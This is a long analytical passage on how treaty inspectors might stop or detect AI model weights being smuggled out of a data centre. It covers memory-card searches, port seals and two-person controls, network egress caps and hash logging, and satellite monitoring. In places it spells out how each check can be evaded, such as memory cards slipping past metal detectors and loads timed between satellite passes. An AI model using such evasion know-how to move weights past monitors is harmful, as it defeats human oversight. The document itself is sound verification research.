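| Device | Size | Capacity | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 2 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Laptop SSD | 80 × 22 × 3 mm | Up to 8 TB | 17 minutes |
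| Data-centre SSD | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | Over 100 TB | 6 minutes |

Memory card capacities are growing more slowly than they used to. *SanDisk's New Memory Card Lets Phones Store a Record 400GB of Data* (Meyer, 2017) reports that microSD cards went from 8 GB to 400 GB in the decade to 2017. Their capacity has grown only fivefold since. Manufacturers said at a 2026 trade show that 8 TB full-size SD cards, which are about as big as a postage stamp, would be available "shortly", according to TechSpot. But a violator does not need them, since the cards already on sale hold enough data.

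The other evidence varies in size. A full checkpoint, which lets an operator resume a training run, also holds running averages for every parameter. It can take up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for this model, which would fill seven microSD cards or two laptop SSDs. A log with 20 numbers for each of a million training steps takes up only about 160 MB, and a configuration file might fit on a few sheets of paper.

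### Why the chemical rules fail here

Part X exempts people and private cars leaving the site from search, and these are the two best ways to take out a memory card. It also exempts arrivals, so an employee could bring in an empty card, fill it with data and carry it out.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state could still agree to searches as an extra exit check. An innocent operator whose staff already walk through detectors would lose little by letting inspectors watch, but a guilty one would probably refuse and cite the exemption.

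Even a full right to search would come too late under the chemical inspection timetable, because an employee could fill a memory card and take it home within three hours of the notice. To catch the card, an independent party would have to screen staff every day.

### What operators and governments already do

Large data center operators screen people every day, mostly to protect customers' data from theft. Microsoft screens everyone with a full-body metal detector when they enter and leave the server area. It allows only approved devices inside and films the front and back of every rack. In an older blog post, Microsoft also recommended searching people and their bags on entry and exit.

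The cameras may be more useful to inspectors than the detectors. Microsoft keeps its recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise, so footage from before the inspection notice should exist. It might show somebody plugging a device into a server, but only if the operator handed it over unedited.

The rules on phones look weaker. Microsoft bars visitors from using personal phones and laptops, except to make emergency calls or take notes, but seems to let them carry the devices into server rooms. It also forbids anyone to plug a phone into a machine. Some phones hold 2 TB, so someone who broke this rule could copy a lot of data, and Microsoft relies on escorts and cameras to detect it.

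Operators also track the drives themselves. Google scans a barcode on each hard drive from purchase to destruction, according to Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*. Drives that fail a test go to a separate area where staff wipe them, and any that cannot be wiped stay in secure storage until somebody physically destroys them. Microsoft does not use USB sticks or external drives to run its services. It requires two employees to supervise any storage media that leave the secure area, and some equipment must be destroyed on site. Amazon's cloud business keeps media that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them, according to AWS's *Data Layer*. Outside auditors may watch its camera feeds and question staff about how they handle media, which is fairly close to what a treaty inspector would want to do.

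The US has similar rules for classified material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* requires companies that store such material to post notices at entrances and exits warning people that they may be inspected. The companies can inspect a random sample of people. They must also take an inventory of Top Secret material every year and have two authorised people present when it is destroyed. The regulation encourages companies to use technical means to prevent unauthorised removal, and they need no further exit controls if those means can reasonably prevent it.

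Device bans are hard to enforce. In 2023, after an airman leaked classified documents on the chat platform Discord, the US defence secretary ordered the military to monitor its secure rooms for electronic devices, according to PBS. Earlier Pentagon restrictions on phones exempted car key fobs and other devices with minimal storage, as Baldor reported for the Associated Press. The exemption was sensible, but a guard cannot tell from the outside whether a key fob contains a 2 TB memory card.

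### What screening can and cannot find

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Server parts and drives in metal cases | Memory cards, which contain very little metal |
| Body scanner | Objects under clothing | Very small, flat objects and anything inside the body |
| X-ray of bags | Loose drives | A card inside a camera or laptop, where one would normally be |
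| Wireless detector | Phones that are transmitting | Ordinary memory cards and phones that are switched off |
| Search by hand | Objects in pockets and bags | Tiny objects, especially late in a guard's shift |
| Trained dog | Storage devices, by their smell | The difference between a forbidden card and a permitted phone |

When operators make a metal detector more sensitive, belt buckles and zips set it off more often. An article in Military Embedded Systems criticises lobby detectors for false alarms and missed threats, and says systems that decode wireless signals instead will give "zero false alarms". That may be true for phones that are switched on, but these systems can't detect an ordinary memory card, which has no transmitter. SanDisk advertises its card as proof against X-rays and magnets, but this only means that screening will not erase it.

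None of these methods can show what is stored on a device. If an inspector finds a memory card with encrypted contents, model weights and personal photographs will both look like random data. A workable rule would therefore have to ban all unapproved storage devices, so that inspectors need only show that someone was carrying one. Staff would have to leave their phones in lockers outside, or nearly everyone would set off a search.

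### A worked screening example

Suppose that 1,000 people leave a site each day and one of them is carrying a drive. The screening detects 90% of drives and gives a false alarm for 5% of people who have none. The expected number of alarms is:

- True alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False alarms: 999 × 0.05 = about 50

Therefore, only 1.8% of alarms are correct. If someone carries out a drive once a year instead of once a day, there will be more than 18,000 false alarms for each drive.

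The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same error rates, assuming the two checks err independently. The last row shows a single check at the door of the server hall, assuming that only 50 of the 1,000 people enter the hall and that the carrier is one of them.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that the drive gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
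| One check for everyone | 50 | 1.8% | 10% |
| Second check for people who set off the first | 2.5 | 24% | 19% |
| Two checks for everyone, either of which can raise an alarm | 97 | 1% | 1% |
| One check at the server hall | 2.5 | 27% | 10% |

Checking people again if they set off the first alarm removes most of the false alarms, but it lets nearly twice as many drives through. The second check should work differently from the first, because a belt buckle that sets off one metal detector will set off another. Moving a single check to the server hall cuts false alarms just as much without missing more drives, because it covers fewer people. Microsoft already screens people at its server halls.

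False alarms would slow screening but not make it impossible. About 51 hand searches a day, at five minutes each, would take a little over four hours. The queue would be longest at a shift change. If half the staff left at once, one pair of inspectors would need about two hours to search the 25 or so people who set off the alarm.

Missed drives are the bigger problem. The 90% figure is reasonable for a drive in a metal case but probably far too high for a memory card. If the first check detects only 20% of cards, four in five get through before any second check.

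Weights can also be copied, so only one copy has to get out, whereas a stopped lorry's load stays on site. Suppose that five employees each carry a copy through the two-stage check, which catches 81% of drives. Inspectors are almost certain to catch at least one of the five, but the chance that at least one copy gets out is 65%. Screening would therefore be much better at exposing a careless violator than at containing the model, and a careful violator would lower the risk of exposure by sending one person with one card.

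### Controls nearer the source

To copy data onto a memory card, an employee needs a port to plug it into, files that can be read elsewhere, and some time alone with the machine. Inspectors could try to deny employees each of these.

Counting and sealing drives would show whether any of the site's own drives were missing. The count has to include serial numbers, since an employee could replace a full drive with an empty one of the same model. Counting would not detect a memory card brought in from outside, and it works for drives but not for files. The American rules on classified material reflect this difference. Top Secret items must normally be numbered in series, but files stored on an approved computer system need not be.

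Disabling ports would stop people from copying the weights onto a card brought in from outside. An administrator can usually reverse a software setting, so it would be better to remove the ports or cover them with numbered seals. A seal on an unused port could stay in place during most repairs, unlike a seal on a rack door. The operator would have to do the same at any office computer that could download the weights, or staff could copy them onto a card there.

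Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key. The operator normally holds the key, so encryption doesn't help if the operator is the suspect. The two sides could agree to each hold part of the key, or to lock the device that stores it in a box with both their seals. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect AI models against the most capable governments. It would have the accelerators keep the keys in their own protected storage and decrypt the weights only inside themselves. Copying the server's disks would then yield nothing readable.

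Current accelerators fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attack. The chips' designers assumed weaker opponents than an operator that owns the chips and can take them apart in private.

Two-person handling makes it harder for an employee to be alone with the machines. The draft standard requires two authorised people present at all times in the most sensitive areas. It also calls for two people to approve important operations on the weights, partly because companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can.

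These measures work better against a thief than against the owner. Three controls that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in a thousand attempts if they are independent, but they are not independent when one company runs them all. A manager who wants the weights copied can order two trusted employees to unseal the port, unlock the key and leave the entry out of the log.

Inspectors would therefore need a share in each control. The seals and one of the two people would have to be theirs, and neither side should be able to use the key alone. This has a commercial precedent. Google says that when it puts equipment in another company's data centre, it runs its own cameras, metal detectors and identity checks in addition to the owner's. The owner has a reason to agree if it wants Google's business, but a suspicious government would have to get the same terms by treaty.

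### Which gives more assurance for the intrusion?

At a declared facility, controls near the source seem better than searches at the gates. They mainly affect the equipment and the few people who work on it, and they would already be operating when a dispute began. Gate searches would screen 1,000 people a day, nearly all of them innocent, and could still miss a memory card. They also need more inspectors. Staffing four pedestrian gates around the clock, with two people at each and eight-hour shifts, takes 24 inspectors, while keeping one at the server hall's door takes three. That second number would be higher at a site with several halls, or one whose technicians often worked in different places at once.

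Source controls also have drawbacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which describes buildings designed to protect trained models from the most advanced states, says that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, which many researchers would strongly dislike. It also requires staff to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between secure areas at different sites, so drives would sometimes leave legitimately and inspectors would have to check them against a list. There is also no settled official standard that a treaty could adopt. In September, the US standards agency NIST was still collecting comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

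Supporters of gate searches can fairly reply that source controls require inspectors to trust a system that the suspect built. The operator may have made a copy before the seals were installed, or kept a server off the inventory. Checking for that means looking closely at the computers, where the company keeps its most valuable secrets. Searching people's pockets reveals almost nothing about how the company trains its models, and an inspector can recognise a drive without understanding the network. The search might also deter an employee who may be willing to keep quiet about a violation but not to carry hidden evidence of it past an inspector.

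This argument is strongest at an undeclared site, where nobody has counted the drives or sealed the ports and a search is the only control inspectors can start on arrival. The MIRI draft's power to search people as they leave would be worth keeping for such sites. But the card would probably be gone before the inspectors arrived, and they might learn more by asking staff who had been near the machines. Baker and colleagues include interviews, but not searches at the gate, among their six main verification methods. They note that interviews are simple and have precedents, but that their value depends on how well the people involved can lie.

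## Could inspectors meter the data leaving over the network?

Inspectors could meter the data leaving a declared facility if the meters were already running when the dispute began. If they had to bring the meters with them, they would probably arrive after the model weights had already been sent out. Even good meters would miss data sent over cables that nobody had found.

### How data leaves, and what a meter records

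Nearly all the data leaving a large data centre travels as light in glass fibres, and a single cable can hold hundreds of them. The cables run through underground ducts and usually enter the building at two or more places, so that accidental damage in one place cannot cut off the whole site. Inside, the fibres end at edge routers, which pass traffic between the site and other networks. Some fibres lead to the public internet, and others are private links to the company's other data centres or to large customers. A site may also have a radio dish on the roof, a satellite terminal for emergencies, and a mobile modem that lets engineers reach the equipment when the main network fails.

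Inspectors could read the routers' counters, which add up the bytes sent through each port, but the operator controls the routers. An optical tap is more independent of the operator. This glass splitter diverts part of the light in the fibre to a recorder and lets the rest continue. It has no software and needs no power, and installing it requires only briefly unplugging the fibre.

The simplest recorder notes volume, meaning how many bytes left and when. A flow record adds the network address they went to. Recording content means keeping or examining the data itself. The US government's Einstein system, which looks for attacks on civilian agencies' networks, started with flow records and moved toward content. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2010), the first version dates from 2003, a 2008 version added a search for known patterns of malicious activity, and a third, still on trial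 in 2010, was designed to inspect whole packets of data as they passed.

Encryption hides the content of the data but not the volume, and usually not the destination address. A tap outside the building might therefore show that a terabyte went abroad at 3:00, but not whether it contained model weights or a film archive. The address may identify only a large cloud company and not the customer who received the data.

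### How quickly could a model leave?

The table uses the same example as before, a trillion-parameter model whose weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. It assumes that the transfer starts at the moment of notice and uses the link's full capacity.

| Link speed | Time to send 1 TB | On the chemical weapons timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | Almost immediately after the notice |
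| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Nearly 24 hours before anyone must record vehicles |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Nearly 22 hours before anyone must record vehicles |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Less than 2 hours before anyone must record vehicles |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | After the longest inspection has ended, unless the state agrees to an extension |

Links at the edge of a data centre typically carry 100 gigabits per second, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, the data would be gone before inspectors could meter it, even if they were already waiting outside the gate.

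A limit on speed would help more. To stop a full terabyte from leaving before inspectors enter, the limit must be below 8 trillion bits divided by the wait in seconds. That is 18.5 megabits a second for the 120 hours that the chemical weapons rules allow between notice and entry, and 93 megabits a second for the 24 hours in the MIRI draft. An operator that let inspectors in after 24 hours instead of 120 could keep five times as much bandwidth, which might be a useful bargaining point.

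Negotiators should base the speed limit on the smallest copy of the model worth taking, since the operator may also hold a less precise version that is half the size. A speed limit does little to stop small files, since a 160-megabyte training log would take about two minutes to leave at 10 megabits a second. It also doesn't prevent deletion, because the command to erase a disk is tiny and enters the site rather than leaving it.

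### A terabyte among ordinary traffic

Whether a terabyte stands out depends on how much data the site normally sends. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four bytes each in English. The table is for a site that serves a trillion tokens a day, and its figure for compressed text is an assumption.

| How the site sends its text | Bytes per token | Sent per day | Average speed | 1 TB as a share of the day's traffic |
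|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 1 | 1 TB | 93 megabits a second | 100% |
| Plain text | 4 | 4 TB | 370 megabits a second | 25% |
| One token per message | 200 | 200 TB | 18.5 gigabits a second | 0.5% |

The last row most closely matches many chat services, which send each token as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in about 200 bytes of labels. For a worst-case estimate, Cankaya and colleagues use that format and assume 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips producing a total of 200 million tokens a second. Such a site would send about 40 gigabytes a second, or a terabyte every 25 seconds.

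Most of this traffic is overhead added to each message, which the operator could cut. Putting ten tokens in each message would reduce the volume by nearly nine-tenths, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that users would hardly notice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses very well and model weights generally do not, so a site could operate under a tighter limit on outgoing data without harming its users.

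Meters also need to take readings often. A terabyte is 0.5% of the daily total, probably less than the difference between Monday's traffic and Sunday's. But a terabyte sent in 80 seconds would more than double the average speed over the five minutes that included the transfer.

### Where a volume cap works

A site serving 10 billion tokens a day as plain text would send an average of 3.7 megabits a second, so a cap of 10 megabits a second would leave room for busy hours. Even if the operator used the entire cap to send out the weights, the transfer would take more than nine days.

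A site serving a trillion tokens a day would need a cap of 1 gigabit per second for the same headroom, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 2.2 hours. A cap gives less protection as the service grows, because the amount of text sent out increases with the number of users while the model stays the same size.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 security standard includes a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data, meant to work even if every other control fails. They say the cap relies on models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that a site where this is not true needs other controls. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the site. They have not yet settled what the limits should be. The cap could also make it infeasible for developers to train one model across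 several sites, because that involves moving large amounts of data between them.

Other businesses fit a cap less well:

- **Video.** A minute of high-definition video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 38 megabytes, as much as 9 million tokens of plain text. A site streaming to 1,000 viewers would send a terabyte every 27 minutes.
- **Backups.** Sending a copy of a full checkpoint (14 TB for this model) to another building is normal practice. It is also exactly what inspectors would be looking for. The operator could keep its backups on site during an inspection, at some risk if the building caught fire.
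- **Shared clouds.** A site may have thousands of customers who encrypt their data, so the operator itself may not know what they are sending. One customer moving a database could look like a model leaving, and a cap would slow down companies that have nothing to do with the suspicion. It would be better to put the accelerators behind a separate meter.

Scher and Thiergart propose a narrower limit, meant to hinder large training runs. Chips would be split into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to everything else. A group could still serve text, but it could not easily join other groups to train a model. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, a group would need only about 8 megabits a second for plain text. However, 100,000 chips arranged this way would still send a combined 6.4 gigabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in 21 minutes. To keep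 weights from leaving, the limit would have to apply to the whole site.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype of these group limits. The basic mechanism was easy to implement and withstood simple attempts to bypass it. MIRI also reports several major downsides and says the prototype was unrealistic in various ways, so the results are encouraging, but the mechanism is far from a tested treaty tool.

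### What AI companies already do

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them more experimental than its other security measures. Because the weights are large, stealing them takes a long time if outgoing traffic is slow enough, and security staff can notice the unusual use of bandwidth and block it. Anthropic said it had not yet reached limits that low. Setting up the controls had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which is the first thing an inspector would want to know.

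Anthropic also said that the controls were a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that proved necessary. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had put off the physical security to go with them. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

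The same October update reports a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic ran it on live traffic and began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic. The signatures caught one rare and harmless fault. A tool like this could eventually help inspectors, because it checks what the outgoing data is and not just how much there is.

Anthropic did not design its 2025 protections to stop employees with access to the weights, or attackers working for a government that had specifically targeted the company. The protections show that a developer can run a business with some control on outgoing data, but inspectors could not rely on a limit that the company can raise itself.

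### Checking content without reading it

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a way for inspectors to check content that they never see. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The scheme has four steps:

1. A gateway at the edge of the site's internal network calculates hashes of everything that enters or leaves. It can sit just inside the point where the outside encryption ends, so that it handles readable data.
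2. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, over a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is going out.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes. The operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, which reruns the work to check that the declared model really produced that output.

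Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, which matters between rival governments. For the site with 100,000 chips, the upper estimate for storage is 1.26 million terabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The inspectors would check only a sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works well against an operator that cheats regularly, but much less well against one that sends out a single terabyte. 3,200 checks spread over a year of that site's traffic would have about a 0.25% chance of finding that terabyte, compared with about 60% if they were concentrated on the 24 hours after the notice. Inspectors should therefore start with the hours after the notice and with any unexplained peaks in volume.

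The design still needs a working demonstration, and it can only detect a transfer afterwards, not stop it. Hidden or disguised transfers limit every control described here, and Cankaya and colleagues regard data concealed in a model's ordinary output as the main unsolved problem.

Taps deeper inside the site could show what the chips were doing as well as what left the building. But as Baker and colleagues point out, they would produce a lot of data. A single tap between servers could fill a 1 TB drive within about ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data or analyse it on the spot. No one has yet found a way to tell from the samples whether a cluster ran only the program its operator declared. The outer boundary is a better place to start if inspectors only need to know whether a model has left.

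### Four controls compared

| Control | Who installs it | How inspectors check that it covers every cable | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Inspectors supply the taps, and the operator's technicians fit them | Survey the cables, then compare the taps' total with the routers' counters and the telecom companies' bills | A brief interruption on each fibre |
| Volume cap | Each side supplies a limiting device, and all traffic passes through both | The same survey, then a test transfer on each link to see whether it slows down at the limit | Small for modest text services, heavy for video, backups and shared clouds |
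| Allow-list of destinations | The operator sets up the filter, and inspectors approve the list | The same survey, then attempts to reach addresses that are not on the list | Small for a research site, very large for a service open to the public |
| Disconnection | The operator unplugs the fibres, and inspectors seal the ports | The same survey, then checks from outside that nothing at the site still answers | All online service |

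Logging is the easiest option to accept, and recording only volume and destination reveals less about customers than recording content would. But logging does not stop a transfer, so by the time inspectors see in the log that a terabyte has left, the copy is already elsewhere.

An allow-list blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. It is a good defence against hackers. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* counts it among three basic measures that together could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of 70 breaches. It is weaker against the operator, who could easily keep a copy at its other data centres, which would be obvious candidates for the list. Inspectors would have to leave those sites off the list or meter them too. A public chatbot has users at millions of changing addresses, so all its traffic would have to go through an approved relay.

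Disconnection is the only one of the four that stops all outgoing data on the cables it covers. It also prevents an administrator at home from logging in to delete files, although staff inside the building could still delete them. A cluster that is only training a model might lose little, because its data is already on site, but a public service would lose all the traffic it could not move elsewhere. A site selling a trillion tokens a day at an assumed $1 per million would lose $8.5 million in sales if it were disconnected for eight and a half days.

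The most practical arrangement for a declared site is probably permanent logging with a generous cap on outgoing data that drops sharply when an inspection begins. The order to lower the cap would have to reach the devices before the notice reached the operator, since even an 80-second delay might matter. The lower cap would limit service only during inspections, which are likely to be rare. But a government with allies on the treaty's council might hear of the request earlier and act before the cap dropped.

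### Has anybody missed a cable?

All four controls depend on a complete list of links, and even willing organisations often do not have one. In November 2007 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told civilian agencies to route their outside connections through a small number of secure gateways. OMB first estimated that the government had about 1,000 internet connections, but the count grew fourfold once agencies reported theirs, according to Route Fifty's *Countdown to 50* (2008). OMB's *Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) Initiative* puts the January 2008 total at more than 4,300.

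Agencies were also slow to close their connections. GAO found that by September 2009 the 16 agencies that ran their own gateways had cut their connections from 3,286 to about 1,753, and that none of the 23 agencies it reviewed had met all the requirements. One data centre is much simpler than a government, and its engineers should have good drawings. But the American agencies had no reason to hide connections from the people counting them.

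Inspectors could begin where the ducts enter the building and trace each fibre to the port where it ends. They could compare the result with the construction drawings and the telecom companies' bills. An instrument that times reflected light can measure the length of an unlabelled fibre, which would show whether it stops in the next room or continues for 40 km. Finally, the operator could unplug every listed link for a few minutes while inspectors checked whether any machine inside could still connect to an outside network.

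Someone also has to make sure that no new link is added later. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes continuously monitoring the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio and sound signals and send the inspectors only an alarm. Cankaya thinks a verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from the most secure areas and run the most sensitive cables through hardened, alarmed conduits when they leave the building.

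Inspectors can do very little of this at an undeclared site before entry. From the perimeter band they might see a dish on a roof, but the fibres run underground. Under rules like those in Part X, they would need the state's consent to fit a tap, and perhaps to open a manhole. The telecom company may have useful records of the previous days' traffic, though in many countries it answers to the government under suspicion. Small links matter too, because a satellite terminal sending 20 megabits a second could transmit a terabyte in about four and a half days, just within the 120-hour wait.

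## What can satellites and sensors outside the fence show?

Satellites can photograph a suspect site without the host government's permission, so they are the best independent check on it during the 48 hours or so before inspectors reach the gates. They can reveal a large removal and roughly how much computing capacity a big data centre has, but they cannot show what is inside a lorry and will usually miss a small removal.

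### Drawing the perimeter from above

The requesting state can use satellite images to draw its perimeter before it files the request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images with pixels smaller than a metre show an industrial site's buildings, security fences, entrances, roads and vehicles. At 50 cm per pixel, the 10-metre gap that Part X requires between the perimeter and any building is 20 pixels wide, so an analyst can measure it.

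Images also help analysts count the exits, so the OPCW knows how many inspectors to send. With two inspectors at each gate in eight-hour shifts, one overlooked gate would leave the team six short. An analyst could miss a tunnel or a gap under trees, and a single picture may not show whether a gate is in use. Several pictures taken over a few weeks would be better, because they could show worn tracks and waiting lorries.

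The images need to be recent. In May 2024 the site of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates contained little more than two construction yards and some storage units. Eighteen months later it held a very large building, and construction of the roof was well advanced. A government relying on an old image could draw a perimeter that cut through a new building, and the inspectors would have to redraw it.

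### Asking for a flight

Paragraph 40 of Part X in the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspection team ask to fly over the site, but says only that the inspected state "may provide" such access, so the state can refuse without breaking any rule. A drone flown over the fence would presumably need the same consent.

An aircraft can fly below the clouds, at an hour the team chooses, and photograph the sides of buildings as well as their roofs. The Federation gives an example from xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12. The Federation points out that a satellite could also have counted the original turbines, so the main advantage of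 a flight may be its timing. An innocent government could offer a flight while the team was still at the airport, giving inspectors a view of the site many hours before they reached it.

### How often can a satellite look?

| Type of satellite | Smallest detail | Time between images of one site | Works at night? | Works through cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | 30 to 50 cm | Hours, if a customer orders them from a large fleet | No | No |
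| Sentinel-2 (free optical) | 10 m | About five days | No | No |
| Commercial radar | About 25 to 50 cm | Hours, from the largest fleets | Yes | Yes |
| HotSat-2 (thermal) | 3.5 m | Probably days, because there are few such satellites | Yes | No |

The resolution figures for the optical and thermal satellites come from the Federation. The radar figures and the time between images are typical of the industry, and they vary with latitude and with how many other customers want the same satellite. Routine monitoring is much less frequent. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* describes a commercial service that photographs 886 data-centre campuses once a week, which gives only a 29% chance of an image of a given campus in any 48-hour period.

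An articulated lorry covers about 33 by 5 pixels in an image with 50 cm pixels, which is enough to recognise it. In a HotSat-2 image, it would be about five pixels long and less than one wide. A GB300 rack on a loading dock would cover only one pixel by two, even in the 50 cm image.

### The chance of seeing a removal

Suppose a satellite passes every 4 hours and loading starts at a random time. If loading takes less than 4 hours, the chance that a satellite passes during it is the loading time in hours divided by 4, so a one-hour loading has a 25% chance of coinciding with a pass. Three passes would occur during a continuous 12-hour operation.

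Optical satellites do worse than this because of darkness and cloud. The last column of the table assumes that half the passes come at night and that cloud independently spoils half of the daytime passes.

| Loading time | What it could remove | Chance of a pass | Chance of a clear daylight image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Six servers, with several crews | 25% | 6% |
| 3 hours | Six servers, with one crew | 75% | 19% |
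| 12 hours | 360 racks, with thirty crews | Certain (three passes) | 56% |
| 46 hours | 1,389 racks, with thirty crews | Certain (11 or 12 passes) | 98% |

The 56% is an average over all starting times. A 12-hour removal in daylight would have an 88% chance of appearing in a clear image, and one entirely at night would have no chance. The 98% is probably too high, because cloud often stays for days. If the sky were equally likely to stay clear or overcast throughout, no number of optical passes could raise the figure above 50%. Radar would solve most of this problem, although its images are harder to interpret.

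The calculation also assumes that the site's managers do not know when satellites will pass overhead. The orbits of commercial satellites are public, so a manager could schedule a three-hour loading between two passes, when no satellite would see it. During a longer removal, staff could close the doors and move the lorries under cover for a few minutes at each pass. Enough satellites to provide a pass every half hour would leave little time to work unseen.

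The requesting state knows when it will file the request, so it can book satellites for the following two days and order an earlier image for comparison. Images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation. Even at $5,000 each, the 12 images needed to cover 48 hours would cost $60,000, a small sum for a government making such a serious accusation.

But a picture taken at the right moment may look ordinary. In the 46-hour removal a lorry leaves every 34 minutes, so if the crews filled one lorry at a time, each image might show only one or two at the loading bay, which is normal for many busy sites. If the bay has a roof, the image may not show the loading at all. Israel National News reported that roofs over two bombed buildings at Iran's Isfahan and Natanz nuclear sites blocked the view from above in satellite pictures that the Associated Press published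 in early 2026. A data centre whose lorries already loaded indoors would not need to build a roof.

### Turquzabad

Satellites recorded a suspect warehouse and yard at Turquzabad, in Tehran, being cleared. On 30 April 2018 Israel announced that it had seized part of Iran's archive of nuclear weapons files from a building about five kilometres away. In *Revealed*, Albright, Heinonen and colleagues used dated satellite images to follow what happened in the yard afterwards.

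| Date of image in 2018 | What it showed |
|---|---|
| 5 May | 15 shipping containers |
| 18 June | All 15 still there |
| 5 July | One container moved from the site |
| 12 July | Five containers gone |
| 19 August | Workers' progress in dismantling a long container |
| 14 September | One container left |
| 26 September | None left |

These images prove that the containers disappeared, but they do not show exactly when, or where they went. The fourth and fifth images are 38 days apart, and a lorry can pick up a container in minutes. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) concludes that some containers had been dismantled and others had been moved intact to an unknown location.

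Israel told the IAEA about the site that summer, while containers were still there, according to Albright and colleagues. They criticise the agency for not asking to visit at once. Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, stressed that it had to remain independent and review other governments' information rigorously. The IAEA put questions to Iran in January 2019 and sent inspectors on 22 February, about five months after the last container had gone.

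By then the ground had changed too. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019), in *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, found that somebody had spread soil or gravel where containers had stood, then covered most of it with rubble. The volume of rubble peaked by 19 February, three days before the visit. They saw little activity before mid-December, but the IAEA dates the start of scraping and landscaping to early November. Experts can evidently disagree by a month about when a clean-up began, even with plenty of images.

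The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium. Further analysis also found low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium, which the IAEA concluded must have come from another, unknown location. Iran suggested that a third party had contaminated the site as sabotage, but offered no evidence. In 2025 the IAEA found that nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both had been stored at the site from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

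The samples therefore gave evidence of what the containers had held, which the images could not provide. Sampling can detect less than a microgram of uranium, but each sample describes only the exact spot it came from (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2019). A thorough clean-up can also defeat it. Satellite images of a clean-up at another Iranian site, Lavisan-Shian, prompted the IAEA to visit in June 2004, but nothing was left that it could usefully sample, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

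Accelerators leave no comparable residue, so inspectors at a data centre would have to rely much more on images. More recent images from Iran show how hard this is. On 19 and 20 June 2025 a satellite photographed 16 cargo lorries on the road to the Fordow enrichment plant, according to This is Beirut's *Satellite Images Show Unusual Activity at Fordow Days Before US Attack*, but counting them did not reveal what they carried. An image from 9 June showed a lorry carrying 18 sealed barrels into a tunnel complex near Isfahan. Some analysts thought the barrels might hold highly enriched uranium, and others suggested a possible deception, according to Balluffier (2026), *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*. The IAEA, which also watched vehicles at these sites by satellite, said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities",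 Newsday reported in February 2026.

### Estimating a data centre's size from its cooling

Satellites can show more about a data centre itself than about the lorries leaving it. Epoch AI, a research group, looks for three features that together distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it turns the first of these into an estimate of computing capacity:

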